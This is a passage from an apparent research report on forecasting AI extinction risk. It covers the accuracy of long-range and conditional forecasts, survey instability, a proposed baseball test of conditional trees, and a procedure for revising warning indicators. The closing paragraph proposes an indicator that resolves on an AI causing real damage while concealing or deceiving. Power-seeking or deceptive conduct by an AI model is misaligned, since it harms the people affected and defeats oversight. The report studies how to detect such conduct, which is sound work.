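Most studies of forecasting accuracy cover no more than two years. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question was open for 214 days. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) is a rare exception. In it, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. According to McCaslin and colleagues' summary of the results, experts still beat simple extrapolation from base rates over 25 years on at least some types of question, although they were much less accurate than over two years. Specialists outperformed generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

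This is mildly encouraging for an indicator due in 2050. However, the study's questions were deliberately about things that change slowly, and forecasters could look at how often countries had built nuclear weapons or split apart in the past. There is no similar record for power-seeking AI. Accurate forecasts of such events would also support only the estimate of P(c), and the estimate of how an event would change the chance of extinction could still be wrong.

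The evidence on conditional forecasts is weaker. Many respondents in *Conditional Trees* at first gave answers that broke the coherence limit, and the answers they corrected to fit it can still be inaccurate.

Their answers also changed between the quick survey and the careful one two months later. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the two surveys was 0.37 for estimates of P(c) and only 0.2 for the conditional forecasts. The average P(c) rose from 24% to 31%. For later questions the correlations were 0.5 and 0.92. Some of this movement may reflect careful thought, but it makes announced revisions harder to test. If someone's forecast would have changed anyway, a change after an indicator resolves is weak evidence that the indicator caused it.

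The two superforecasters who raised their forecasts of U about fourfold within a year illustrate the problem. Large increases can be rational, but they should be uncommon. A coherent forecaster at 1% can't see more than a 25% chance of ever reaching 4%, because otherwise the average of their possible future forecasts would exceed 1%. Two people out of seven is compatible with that limit, especially since they may have reacted to the same news. All four indicators in the later survey were still open, which is more awkward for the method. Either the list had missed whatever changed these two people's minds, or working through the scenarios had changed them.

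Baseball could provide a much cleaner test, because the outcome of a game is known within hours. Before each game, forecasters could estimate a team's chance of winning, then its chance if it led after five innings. Over several hundred games, researchers could check how often the teams that did lead went on to win. They could also ask for a new forecast when a team led after five innings and compare it with the conditional forecast made before the game. A poor result would be evidence against conditional trees, since people should find baseball easier to forecast than extinction. It would be harder to generalise from a good result, because baseball forecasters can learn from the records of many thousands of games.

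### When to revise or retire an indicator

These results suggest a procedure that an organisation could adopt when it first chooses its indicators.

1. Record each person's P(U), P(c) and both conditional forecasts, with the date and the reasons. Ask separately about a mild and a serious way for the question to resolve yes.
2. Collect all the forecasts again every year. Ask for some of them twice, a few weeks apart, to learn how much people's answers vary when little has happened.
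3. When an indicator resolves, ask for a new forecast of U before showing people their old answers or anyone else's. Compare the change with the one they announced, and with changes among people watching indicators that are still open.
4. If the change is much smaller than announced, find out why. If the event met the criteria only trivially, write a stricter question. If it was serious and people still didn't move, ask them to reconsider their conditional forecasts for similar indicators.
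5. Recalculate the scores whenever P(c) changes substantially. Stop paying to monitor an indicator if it has become almost certain, if its source has closed, or if it adds too little to the others to justify the cost. Keep it if a decision depends on when it happens.
6. Never edit the criteria of an open question to rescue it. Give the new version a new name, collect new forecasts for it and go on scoring the old one, so that the record includes the failures.
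7. If forecasts of U change a lot while the indicators stay quiet, ask people what moved them and turn the answers into new candidates.

Forecasters shouldn't drop an indicator merely because nothing has happened yet, since the absence of a warning is part of what they hoped to learn. Adding questions that resolve sooner would help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of how well each type of forecaster does. An organisation could choose some of those milestones as steps towards its 2030 indicators and find out within a year or two whether its estimates of P(c) were badly off.

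ZD30 is the obvious place to begin. The institute could record the probable yes and ask the original respondents what they now think of U. It could then build a replacement from the second alternative, which requires real damage and a panel's finding of concealment or deception. One corrupted database might meet the $10,000 threshold, so the replacement should probably set a higher one.
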